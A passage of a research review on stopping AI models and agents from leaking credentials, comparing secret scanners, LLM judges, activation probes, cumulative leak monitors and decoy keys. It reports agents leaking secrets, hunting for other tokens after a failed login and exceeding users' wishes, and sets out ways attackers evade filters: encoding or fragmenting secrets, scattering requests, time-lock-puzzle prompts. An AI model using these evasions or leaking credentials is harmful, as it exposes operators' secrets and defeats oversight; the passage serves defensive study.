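Both depend heavily on the test material. Rahman and colleagues used issue reports, in which programmers describe faults in software. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) tested nine scanners on 194 credentials in code that one organisation's web applications sent to visitors' browsers. Mishra used generated keys of ten types.

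| Source | Material | Scanner | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Issue reports | TruffleHog | 55% | 94% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Issue reports | Gitleaks | 49% | 90% |
| Gorijala | Web application code | TruffleHog | 90% | 37% |
| Gorijala | Web application code | SecretFinder | 4% | 32% |
| Mishra | Generated keys | TruffleHog | 100% | 60% |
| Mishra | Generated keys | Gitleaks | 100% | 80–90% |
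| iTnews, on Apiiro | Agent settings files | TruffleHog | not given | 57% of files |
| iTnews, on Apiiro | Agent settings files | Gitleaks | not given | 50% of files |

TruffleHog's recall ranges from 37% to 94%, and most of the difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the secrets. Rahman and colleagues collected their test strings with 761 regular expressions, so the set contains only secrets that a pattern can find. In Gorijala's set, 91 of the 194 credentials were either 32-character gateway keys with no prefix or encrypted settings, and TruffleHog detected none of them.

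Gorijala added six rules to TruffleHog for formats common in the test set. On a subset of 129 credentials, these rules raised TruffleHog's recall from 7.0% to 49.6%. An operator can therefore improve recall substantially by writing rules for the formats its own systems use.

Gorijala also wrote SecretSifter, the scanner that found the most credentials in the test, 151 of 194. The paper's main claim, that 27 credentials were missed by all nine scanners, is doubtful because its breakdown by type lists 189 found by SecretSifter, not 151. The TruffleHog figures do add up.

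Precision depends on how common secrets are in the material. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) used a sample that was half secrets, and notes that a tool flagging every string in it would have a precision of 50%. Flagging every one of Rahman and colleagues' candidate strings gave a precision of 6.8%. A chatbot's answers contain secrets far more rarely. If a service gives a million harmless answers and 100 that leak, a filter that catches 90 of the leaks and has a false-alarm rate of 1% will raise 10,090 alarms. Fewer than 1% of them will be correct.

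### What false alarms cost

SecretFinder found 63 credentials in Gorijala's test and raised 1,402 false alarms, because web code is full of identifiers and file fingerprints that look random. *Argus* (2025) counted 370 false alarms from TruffleHog and 635 from Gitleaks on ten popular code repositories. The ranking of scanners by false alarms can also change with the text they scan. Mishra's scanner raised the most false alarms on constructed examples and the fewest on 292,527 lines of real code. All ten of its findings in the real code were false alarms, and six came from one sample web address in documentation.

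A false alarm that takes a few minutes to dismiss in a code review can break a running agent's task. For example, version-control software labels each change with a 40-character hexadecimal string, which usually has an entropy above 3.5 bits per character. If a filter replaces that label with a placeholder, an agent that needs it cannot continue.

False alarms also wear people down. Rahman and colleagues warn that developers who get too many stop paying attention, and Gorijala lists organisations suppressing their scanners as one of five ways credentials reach live applications. The Claude Code leak began with similar fatigue. Users saved their passwords to a file by switching off the permission prompts, which were a safeguard, for individual commands.

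### When the text does not match

Normalisation only reverses the changes that a filter's author anticipated. Gorijala's set included 37 encrypted credentials whose decryption key was beside them in the same code. Any visitor could have recovered them, but the scanners that search only the code as written found none. A language model can change a secret's form much more freely than a fixed program can, for instance by translating or describing it. A plain search would not have caught the Social Security numbers that Fairoze and colleagues made Gemini 3.1 Pro encode.

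A text filter also cannot search the pixels of an image. TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* describes more than 13,000 screenshots that coding agents posted publicly to show reviewers that a visual change had worked. The screenshots included internal billing records, though TechRadar gives no count of credentials. An operator can run text-recognition software on images first, but small reading errors can prevent an exact match. At 99% accuracy per character, the software would read a 32-character key perfectly only about 72% of the time.

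A filter that checks each message separately will also miss a secret that leaves in pieces. Searching the whole conversation finds the secret if the pieces are adjacent, but other text may separate them. The filter can look for fragments instead, at the risk of more false alarms. If the key is 16 letters and digits, a reply of 1,000 random letters and digits would contain one of its three-character fragments about 6% of the time, but would practically never contain an eight-character one. Matching longer fragments therefore causes few false alarms, but an attacker can still get the key out by sending very short ones.

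Finally, a filter can leak information by blocking. If it blocks a reply only when the reply contains a live secret, an attacker can have the model repeat a guess and learn from the block that the guess was right. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues found the same weakness in refusals that gave away information, but a filter does so every time. This hardly matters for a long random key, which nobody will guess whole, but a four-digit PIN takes about 5,000 guesses on average. Fragment matching makes the problem worse because an attacker can then confirm a long key one part at a time.

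A rule that blocks every string in the credential's format doesn't reveal whether a guess is correct, because it blocks wrong guesses too. For a four-digit PIN, that would mean blocking every four-digit number. Where this is impractical, the operator can limit how many blocked replies one user may trigger.

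## Classifiers, activation probes and running leak counts

Developers build learned safeguards by labelling examples of attacks and harmless cases, then training a program to tell them apart. A fixed rule can only find what its author described in advance, but the trained program can recognise a request for a password in wording that no rule covers. However, its developers cannot say exactly which requests it will miss.

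Text classifiers and LLM judges analyse a model's inputs and outputs, including its prompts, answers and actions. Activation probes analyse the numbers that the model computes internally before it answers. Cumulative monitors keep a running total of how much of a secret has leaked over a whole conversation.

### Reading prompts and answers

A text classifier scores each piece of text and blocks any that scores above a threshold the operator chooses. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless text. An LLM judge is a general language model that receives the text and written instructions on what to look for, so the operator can change its policy by rewriting the instructions.

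Because judges classify text by its meaning, they can catch leaks that contain no matching string. Holtzman and West give the example of a financial assistant told not to mention that its company is short of capital. Its report on an unrelated topic uses phrases such as "running out of money", which no key pattern would match.

A classifier can also miss an attack if it reads the prompt or the answer alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic guards its models against requests about weapons. An earlier version of the defence used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. Attackers got past the first by scattering pieces of a request through a long harmless text. They got past the second by having the model answer in substitute terms that made sense only alongside the prompt. Anthropic replaced both with an exchange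 classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer together while the model is still writing.

Hired attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old version and 2 in 226,000 on the new one. The rate fell by about half, but two cases are too few to rule out chance. The same reasoning should apply to credentials, since a list of words that encodes a key looks harmless to anyone who hasn't read the request for it.

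Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking everything with a judge as capable as the model it guards could double the cost. Developers therefore use a cascade, where a cheap classifier reads all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to a better one. In Anthropic's final version, the cheap classifier passed on about 5.5% of real traffic, and the system refused 0.05%. The system cost about a fortieth as much to run as the exchange classifier alone. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious vulnerability.

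### Judging actions

An agent can leak a credential by running a command, without writing anything to the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge that decides whether each risky command may run. The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the judge to approve a command. It also strips out the tool output, where injected instructions usually arrive.

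The judge can often work without the missing text. If a file contains an instruction to send the computer's environment variables to an outside address, the agent's command to send them is suspicious whatever prompted it. The rules also block an agent that fails to log in and then starts searching for other tokens. The assistant in the GitLab incident did much the same when its usual file was missing.

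The judge first quickly decides whether to allow or block an action, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it reviews the same material again, this time reasoning at length. The second review removes most false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions.

| Measure | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
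| Misses on 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

Human approval seems to be much worse than the judge at stopping dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who each saw one clearly dangerous command among the usual permission prompts. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the judge blocked 89%. People may take less care in a test environment than with their own files, but Claude Code's actual users approve 97% of prompts.

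Apollo Research, an AI safety company, then attacked the judge with synthetic cases. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the judge more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, and the judge's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also added a rule that the judge should never approve sending secrets outside, even if the user asks. The judge therefore no longer has to assess whether the user consented when secrets are involved, and consent was the question it most often got wrong.

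### What a fast filter cannot recognise

More training would presumably lower these miss rates further, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) proved in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that, for some models, no efficient input filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The proof assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model and cannot read the model's internals. It also assumes that harmless prompts vary widely and that the filter must let nearly all of them through. Finally, it makes the cryptographic assumption that time-lock puzzles exist.

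A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can unlock, but only after a set amount of computing. In the classic version, the solver takes a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes. With r = 2, n = 77 and t = 10, the remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16.

Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can skip them by replacing 1,024 with its remainder after division by 6 × 10, which is 4, and then calculating 2⁴, which is 16. When the primes are very large, nobody knows how to skip the squarings without knowing the primes. Extra computers do not help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

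In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle and disguises the puzzle as a string of random digits. A text generator, which normally uses random digits to choose its words, uses this string instead and writes a prompt that looks like any other harmless prompt. The model can recover the string, take the time needed to solve the puzzle and carry out the request. A filter that could spot the prompt would have to break the puzzle in less time than the assumption allows.

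Ball and colleagues prove the theorem by constructing such a model for the purpose, but they do not show that every commercial model would unlock such a prompt. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorem by suggesting that there will always be a way through. This idea has some practical support, since most ways of disguising harmful prompts got more of them past two widely used filters in small experiments by Ball and colleagues. An earlier version of their paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), also proves a stronger result, that no practical filter works, whatever its speed relative to the model's. This result holds only if the model cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key.

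The limit on input filters matters less for secrets than for weapons advice. Ball and colleagues point out that output filters are trivial to build when it is easy to check whether an output is harmful. An exact match is enough to catch a known credential if the answer contains it in plain form, however cleverly the prompt was disguised.

The difficulty returns when the answer encodes the key. A second theorem shows that a specially built model can give harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. In that theorem, the harm appears only after much more computing than the filter can do, but an attacker who has obtained an encoded key can have enough time to do it.

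Neither theorem applies to a credential that never enters the context, because the model then has no credential to encode. They also don't cover safeguards that read the model's internals, but this doesn't guarantee that such safeguards work.

### Reading the model's internal states

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token (a word or word fragment) as a list of numbers, often thousands long, called a hidden state or activation. The simplest activation probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results.

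Probes need very little extra computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, so they are a natural first stage for a cascade.

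Activation probes are weakest on text unlike their training data. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on prompts of up to a million tokens. A probe that averaged its score over the whole text missed 99% of such requests, because the harmless text lowered the average. A version that took the highest score from any ten consecutive tokens missed 3%.

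That improved probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a judge, missed 14% and 21% respectively. Letting the judge decide the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain gave a lower overall error than either alone, though the error bars are wide. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attackers.

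### A probe for stolen credentials

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) applies the idea to credentials, with a prototype that combines a probe, a monitor that adds up leakage, and decoy secrets. The probe is designed to detect that a model is about to use a credential improperly, before the model has written anything.

The probe reads the hidden states at the last token of the prompt and at the point where the model is about to choose its first word. Both positions come after the secret and the query, so their states can reflect the two together. The states at the credential itself cannot reveal an attack that comes later, because in this type of model each token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it. If a key appears in the system prompt and the user's question follows, the states at the key are identical whether the user asks about the weather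 or asks for the key.

The probe averages the states at these positions and measures how far the result lies from normal. To define normal, Chauhan and Revankar recorded the same numbers for 500 harmless prompts. For each number i they calculated the mean, μᵢ, and the variance, σᵢ². A new prompt with values zᵢ then has a distance from this baseline:

D = √ Σᵢ (zᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ²

Dividing by the variance puts all the numbers on the same scale. Suppose there were only two numbers, and a prompt was three standard deviations from the mean on the first and one on the second. Its distance would be √(9 + 1), or about 3.2. The actual calculation adds a small constant to each variance to avoid dividing by nearly zero. A fuller version would also account for how the numbers vary together, but 500 prompts are too few to estimate that for thousands of numbers, and trying it gave unstable results.

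The probe calculates one distance for each of eight late layers, multiplies each by a learned weight, and feeds the results into a neural network with 9,473 parameters, which produces the final score. Because the network receives only distances, it has no information about the direction in which a prompt is unusual. A harmless prompt quite unlike the 500 in the baseline could therefore also score high.

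Chauhan and Revankar compared the probe with four text detectors on the open model Qwen-7B. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R).

| Detector | AUROC | F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substring matching | 0.73 | 0.51 | 8% |
| Fuzzy matching | 0.80 | 0.62 | 11% |
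| LlamaGuard | 0.85 | 0.73 | 18% |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.90 | 0.79 | 9% |
| Activation probe | 0.998 | 0.990 | 1.5% |

The probe also remained effective when attackers asked for the credential in encodings it had not been trained on, while several of these encodings weakened the text detectors. But the comparison favours the probe because it was trained specifically on credential attacks, whereas LlamaGuard is a general safety classifier from Meta. The text detectors also read the model's answers, which contain nothing to find when the model refuses. Chauhan and Revankar call these controlled-lab results, since they knew where each credential was in the prompt.

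A separate study supports the claim that a signal exists before the answer begins. In *The Model's Tell*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) ended each prompt with a sentence in which the model announces that it will disclose its instructions, then measured the probability the model assigned to each word of that sentence. Across 11 models, these probabilities separated leak attempts from ordinary questions with an AUROC of at least 0.94, even for kinds of attack absent from training. The method needs only word probabilities, which common software for running models already provides.

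Zhang and colleagues also found good reason to distrust very high scores. When they used the probabilities of the prompt's own last 20 tokens instead, the AUROC for one Llama model was 0.95 on familiar attacks but 0.61 on new ones. The detector had apparently learned the wording of the familiar attacks. Chauhan and Revankar used separate attack templates for training and testing only where possible, and say their own high figures need independent checks.

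They then tested their monitors together on a mixture of public prompt-injection benchmarks.

| System | Attacks detected | False-alarm rate | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 60% | 15% | 120 ms |
| Output filter | 55% | 8% | 50 ms |
| Prototype without the probe | 71% | 0.8% | 14 ms |
| Probe only | 88% | 1.5% | 1 ms |
| Full prototype | 94% | 1.8% | 16 ms |

The probe did noticeably worse here than on the first test, where its F1 of 0.990 implies a recall of at least 98%. The full prototype responds when any monitor triggers an alarm, so it catches more attacks than the probe but also raises more false alarms.

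An operator who rents a model from another company usually cannot access its activations, and so can use only the 71% version. Chauhan and Revankar did not test whether a probe trained on one model works on another. They also describe tool arguments as a severe blind spot, because agents often use credentials there and the prototype's monitors do not read them. Anthropic's judge does read tool calls.

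### When attacks are rare

Rare attacks cause the same problem for probes as rare leaks do for pattern filters. Suppose a deployment receives a million prompts and one in 10,000 is an attack. Its probe has the 1.5% false-alarm rate from the study and an assumed recall of 99%, since Chauhan and Revankar do not report recall for that test.

Of one million prompts, 100 are attacks, and the probe catches 99 of them. It also flags 1.5% of the 999,900 harmless prompts, or about 15,000, so only about one alarm in 150 is real. In a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, 98.5% of the same probe's alarms would be correct.

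The figure of 15,000 is uncertain because the study measured false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts, so 1.5% means about 15 cases. The true number per million could reasonably be anywhere from 9,000 to 25,000. Recall makes much less difference. At the 88% recall from the combined test, there would be 88 true alarms, and the number of false alarms would stay the same.

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. This explains why Kramár and colleagues, when choosing their threshold, weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. At 0.05%, the share of real traffic that Anthropic's weapons classifiers refused, a classifier would raise about 500 false alarms per million prompts.

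A second stage can get much closer to that. Claude Code's second stage cleared about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but also wrongly cleared about 4% of the synthetic leaks the first stage had caught. If a second stage did equally well here, about 700 false alarms and 95 true ones would remain, so roughly one alarm in eight would be real.

If every alarm ended the session, a deployment with no second stage would interrupt about 15,000 harmless tasks to stop 99 attacks. When the judge in Anthropic's Claude Code blocks a command, the agent instead receives the reason and can try a safer route. Claude Code stops and asks a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so a single false alarm usually leads to just one more attempt.

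### Adding up small leaks

Cumulative monitors target secrets that leak one piece at a time. They estimate how much each reply reveals and act when the total reaches a limit.

Chauhan and Revankar's monitor uses a small model called a critic, which receives the reply, the conversation so far, and 17 candidate sets of secrets, one of which is real. The critic estimates how likely each candidate is, given the reply. If it assigns probability p to the real set, the reply scores log₂(17p) bits.

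A reply that reveals nothing leaves the real set no more likely than the others, so p is 1/17 and the score is zero. If p rises to one half, the score is 3.09 bits. If the critic is certain, p is 1 and the score is log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits, the maximum for one turn. A reply that prints a whole 128-bit key therefore scores no more than one that reveals just enough to rule out the other 16 candidates. Adding candidates raises the maximum slowly, and counting all 128 bits would take 2¹²⁸ candidates.

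The main test used a limit of 10 bits. The monitor removes suspicious words from replies once the running total reaches 9 bits and blocks the reply at 10. Two replies can add at most about 8.2 bits, so the monitor never acts before the third reply. Chauhan and Revankar leave large sudden leaks to the probe and the text detector.

The monitor was tested on 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns. In each conversation, the attacker tried to extract a little of the secret in four to eight of the turns. The monitor detected 90% of the attacks, on average at turn nine, and blocked nothing by mistake. LlamaGuard, which checked each turn separately, detected 12%, and substring matching detected none. With 50 conversations, the monitor's true detection rate could plausibly be between 79% and 96%.

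Every conversation in this set contained an attack, so the test gives little evidence about long harmless conversations, where small errors could add up. If the critic overestimated the leakage from each harmless reply by a tenth of a bit, an innocent user would reach the 10-bit limit after 100 turns. The method can also underestimate leakage, because it is designed to estimate a lower bound, so a total below 10 bits does not prove that fewer than 10 bits have leaked.

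The attacks that the monitor missed came early in conversations that ended before the total reached the limit. Leaks may often come early. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) tested scripted conversations between agents and found that 188 of 311 first disclosures (60.5%) came between the first and third turns. Agents revealed the protected value in about 26% of turns when asked to confirm something, compared with less than 3% for any other kind of turn. An attacker can also reset the total by starting a new session, unless the operator stores it for each user.

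Cumulative monitors have to know the secrets behind an agent's messages so they can compare the two, as Chauhan and Revankar's critic does. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) shows that even perfect knowledge of how often an agent sends each message does not determine how much it leaks. For example, an agent that answers "blue" half the time and "green" half the time leaks nothing if it picks at random, but can leak one bit per answer if the colour depends on whether a digit of the secret is odd or even.

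A judge that knows the secret can also reread the whole conversation after every turn. The judge in *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025) raises an alarm if the conversation clearly implies the secret or the attacker has privately guessed it with high confidence. The second check works only in simulations, because an operator cannot read a real attacker's private guesses.

Operators can avoid estimating leakage from replies by limiting what the model receives. *PlanTwin* (2026) describes software that gives an outside model only abstract descriptions of a user's files and records, with a fixed disclosure budget for each item. In a 58-task session, the budgets ran out and the software excluded eight items completely, but the quality of the model's plans fell by only 0.8%. For a credential, the budget can be zero if the deployment has a broker.

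## Decoy secrets in prompts and in training

Decoy secrets are fakes that the operator plants, whereas filters, classifiers and probes try to stop real credentials from leaking. Researchers also call decoys honeytokens or canaries, and they use the same terms for four different practices.

| Use | Where the fake secret is | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Among real credentials, in a file, a database or a model's context | Detect a leak or break-in; prevent misuse only if the alarm leads to action |
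| Misdirection | In the prompt, where an attacker may take it for the real secret | Possibly prevent disclosure of the real secret |
| Decoy training | In the examples used to fine-tune a model | Possibly teach the model which string to protect or give up |
| Training marker | In text that someone may train a model on | Measure whether the model memorised the text |

One fake key can do more than one of these jobs. For example, a key that misleads an attacker also raises an alarm if the operator monitors attempts to use it.

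### Honeywords

In *Honeywords*, Juels and Rivest (2013) proposed storing false passwords beside real ones. A careful website stores only a hash of each password, which is the output of a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. A thief who steals the file has to hash likely passwords until one matches.

In Juels and Rivest's scheme, the password file holds hashes of one real password and several decoys, called honeywords, for each account. A separate server, the honeychecker, records which password is real. A thief who cracks every hash still does not know which password the user chose, and logging in with a honeyword sets off an alarm. Honeywords therefore detect a theft after it has happened, and they prevent some misuse if the site locks the account in response.

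*The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy* (Huang, Bauer and Reiter, 2023) defines two ways honeywords, or decoy passwords, can fail. A miss occurs when a thief who has stolen the password file picks the real password first. With n honeywords, the best possible miss rate is 1/(n + 1), or 5% for 19 honeywords. A false alarm occurs when someone who has not stolen the file enters a honeyword.

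Keeping both rates low is hard when people choose their own passwords, because thieves often know the same person's passwords from other sites. A thief who knows that someone uses Rover2019 elsewhere will immediately pick Rover2021 from a list of otherwise unrelated words. The site could hide it among similar honeywords such as Rover2020, but then anyone who knows the real password can guess a honeyword and trigger the alarm on purpose. Huang and colleagues found no existing method that balances the two errors well.

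Research has found that honeywords for a password from a password manager have to come from the same generator as the real password. This is encouraging for API keys, since a provider usually issues all its keys in one known format.

Das and Kundu (2025) report in *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* that no major login platform has adopted honeywords. They blame the lack of a standard way to add honeywords to existing login systems, and false alarms from typing errors and autocorrection. Their comparison of honeyword methods is less reliable, because it shows the best-informed attackers succeeding least often (8.7% of the time for one method, against 20% for the least informed). The figures for the weaker attackers are Das and Kundu's own estimates.

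### Making a decoy look real

An attacker who can recognise decoys will avoid them. *PHANTOM* (2026) criticises the established tools because they generate decoys in a fixed way, regardless of the organisation using them. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes a small check in which cloud storage folders with placeholder names and obviously fake contents attracted much less interest than plausible ones, but it gives no numbers.

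Language models can write more convincing decoys. In *Act as a Honeytoken Generator!*, Reti, Becker and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT the names, email addresses and birth dates of 1,000 people from a real data breach and asked it to invent passwords for them. They hid each person's real password among 19 invented ones. An attack program trained on a million leaked passwords then tried the most likely candidates until it had made 500 failed logins.

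With the two instructions to ChatGPT that worked best overall, the program found about 140 of the 1,000 real passwords. Reti and colleagues estimate that random guessing would find about 27, so the honeywords were still fairly easy to recognise. In their main result, a scaled-down attack succeeded 15.15% of the time, compared with 29.29% for Juels and Rivest's methods. The older figure comes from a different study, so part of the gap may be due to different passwords.

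A fake API key needs the right prefix, length and mix of characters, but it doesn't have to imitate anyone's personal habits. Chauhan and Revankar, whose prototype also includes the activation probe and the leak counter, generate decoys with a character bigram model. For each key format, the model records how often one character follows another in a collection of real keys. The generator then builds a decoy one character at a time, picking each at random according to how often it followed the previous character in the real keys.

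The counts could reveal something about the real keys. If Q is followed by z in only one key, a count of 1 for that pair gives away part of the key. Chauhan and Revankar therefore add random noise to every count, which provides a guarantee called differential privacy. Take two collections of keys, D and D′, that differ in a single key. For any set S of possible noisy tables of counts,

Pr(S | D) ≤ e^ε × Pr(S | D′)

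The number ε (epsilon) controls the noise. Changing one key can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 10.5% if ε is 0.1, and by a factor of up to 2.7 if ε is 1.

The guarantee limits what the generator reveals about any one real key, but it does not show that the decoys look real. Adding more noise hides the real keys better but makes the decoys' character pairs less realistic. A model of neighbouring characters also can't reliably produce a valid checksum, because the checksum depends on the whole key.

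Chauhan and Revankar therefore tested the decoys' realism separately. They checked the variety of characters, character pairs, format and runs of digits, and trained a neural network to tell decoys from real keys. Their results table gives detection rates but no scores from these tests, so it is unclear how realistic the decoys were.

### Setting the alarm

The model may alter a decoy slightly when it leaks it, so the detector scores how closely each output resembles a decoy. Chauhan and Revankar use split conformal calibration to set the alarm threshold from the scores of harmless examples. Suppose the operator scores 999 harmless outputs and wants a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. The threshold is then the 990th lowest score. A new harmless output is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 1,000, so it has at most a 10 in 1,000 chance of scoring above the threshold.

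This works only if the new outputs resemble the ones used for calibration. If users start asking the deployment for different things, the false-alarm rate can rise.

On a small set of scenarios, the detector had perfect precision and recall with and without calibration, and it caught 99% of leaks of a single decoy. Calibration removed the need to tune the threshold by hand. On the public prompt-injection benchmarks, decoy detection caught only 30% of attacks and 6% of the slow, multi-turn ones. Many attacks never touch a decoy, so even a perfect detector would miss them. Adding an input filter raised detection on the public benchmarks to 82%, with a false-alarm rate of 15%.

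### The chance of an alarm

Suppose the model's context holds m real credentials and k decoys, and an attacker gets one of them out. If the attacker cannot tell them apart, the chance of getting a decoy is k/(m + k). The detector misses a leaked decoy with probability β and catches it with probability 1 − β. The chance of an alarm is therefore

Pr(alarm) = k/(m + k) × (1 − β)

With one real key, four decoys and a 5% miss rate, this is 4/5 × 0.95 = 0.76.

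The decoys raise no alarm in the other 24% of cases. Most of the harm comes from the 20% in which the attacker gets the real key. The 4% in which the attacker gets a decoy that the detector misses usually do little harm. Adding decoys therefore helps more than improving the detector. With nine decoys, the attacker gets the real key only 10% of the time, and the chance of an alarm rises to about 86%. More decoys can raise that chance further, but never above 95%.

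The chance of an alarm is 1 − 0.05⁴, or more than 99.999%, only if all four decoys leak and the detector's misses are independent, so it would be wrong to count the decoys as four separate chances to catch the attacker.

The formula also fails if the attacker has information about which key is real. If the attacker picks the real key with probability q, the chance of an alarm is (1 − q)(1 − β). This is about 0.48 at q = 1/2, and 0 if the attacker always knows which key is real. A label such as "production database" beside the real key, or a visible tool call that uses it, would be enough to reveal it. Chauhan and Revankar therefore call the formula a modelling assumption and not a security theorem.

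Their design avoids such clues by having the software that runs the tools look up real credentials in its own labelled list, while the text the model reads does not mark any key as real. If the real keys never enter the context, m is 0 and the chance of an alarm is 95%. Storing the keys separately then prevents their disclosure, and the decoys only reveal that someone tried to get them.

### Decoys against attacking agents

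Attackers increasingly use AI agents. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested whether such agents fall for decoy credentials, using a mock web service whose records anyone with a valid key could export. At first, the service leaked a real key on a debugging page and had decoys elsewhere. In both runs with decoys, the agent found the real key and exported the records within six requests, without visiting any decoys. Two runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that an attacker can ignore decoys that are not in its way.

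Ghifiardi then put the decoy where the leak had been and ran 60 sessions with a small model of 4 billion parameters.

| Debugging page | Sessions with records exported | Sessions with attacker cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Offers a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak accounted for all the prevention in this test. The decoy let the service detect and block the attacker. The instructions told the agent where to look, so the test probably overstates how often an agent would find the decoy unaided. With only 20 sessions per condition, the true export rate with either defence could be as high as 16%.

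An alarm can still prevent later misuse. In another test, Ghifiardi had the attacker log in to a decoy server with a valid key. The real service began refusing the key within about 0.3 seconds of the login attempt, while another client made 100 requests without interruption.

Commercial models may be better at spotting traps than the small models in these tests. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an attack agent that identified open-source honeypots (decoy computer systems) 97% of the time when its prompt listed clues to look for, but 19% without that list. In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026), an agent hunting for software flaws was told only that the code might contain decoys. It still spent about 30% of its output on them and found 37.2% fewer real flaws than an agent given the same warning did in code without decoys.

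A general warning therefore seems to help an attacker much less than knowing how to recognise a decoy. Anyone can study open-source honeypots for clues, so an operator has good reason to generate its own decoys and keep the method private. However, neither result involved decoy credentials.

### A false prompt beside the real one

An operator can add a decoy instruction or secret to the system prompt, hoping the model will reveal it instead of the real one. Some teams did this in a 2024 competition.

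In *PSM*, Jawad and Brunel (2025) placed a decoy sentence before 60 system prompts, telling the model that it was a superhero. They attacked three small OpenAI models with three sets of extraction requests, and another model judged whether each reply contained a paraphrase of the real prompt. Using two collections of prompts, they made 18 comparisons between results with and without the decoy.

The decoy lowered the attackers' average success rate in 12 comparisons, raised it in four and made no difference in two. With GPT-4.1-mini, the rate fell in every comparison, in one case from 42% to 21%. With GPT-4o-mini, it rose in four of six comparisons, and near-verbatim copies of the real prompt became more common in all six. A plain instruction not to reveal the prompt worked better than the decoy in 15 of the 18 comparisons. The superhero sentence was a crude decoy, and a more plausible one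 might work better.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a fake prompt on three open models. The models stayed useful, but leaks still scored between 5.25 and 6.20 on a scale from 1 to 10. The test included no undefended models for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the decoy helped.

They also attacked 1,200 public applications and extracted the system prompts of 1,064. About 17 of these (1.6%) exposed access secrets such as API keys. Neither study tested a fake credential beside a real one, so there is no direct evidence that a decoy key would have protected those applications.

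*PromptKeeper* (2024) uses a false prompt only after detecting a leak. It then has the model answer again from a generic dummy prompt of about the same length, because blocking the answer could confirm an attacker's guess. However, a false alarm gives an ordinary user an answer from a model without its proper instructions. Yang and colleagues found that PromptKeeper leaked less than the fake prompt on all three models but was less useful. On Llama 2, its usefulness was 3.99 out of 10, compared with 7.11 for the fake prompt.

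### Redirecting an accidental leak

A decoy may also divert accidental leaks in a model's stories away from the secret. Holtzman and West told their models to keep a secret word out of a story and to focus on another word instead, without mentioning that word either. For example, they paired "violin" with "copper". As before, a reader model tried to pick the right story out of two.

The decoy worked best with Llama 4 Maverick. The reader's success on the real secret fell from 79% to 51%, no better than chance, and the reader identified the decoy word 71% of the time. With DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, success on the real secret fell by 16 to 19 percentage points. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the decoy did not redirect the leak.

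When the reader had up to 20 guesses at the exact word, it found the real secret in 12 of 75 trials (16%), compared with 44 of 150 (29%) for the same five models without a decoy. It found the decoy in nine trials and never found both words in the same trial. Holtzman and West see this as a sign that a model writes toward one word or the other. That evidence is weak, because we would expect only one or two trials with both words even if finding one had no effect on finding the other.

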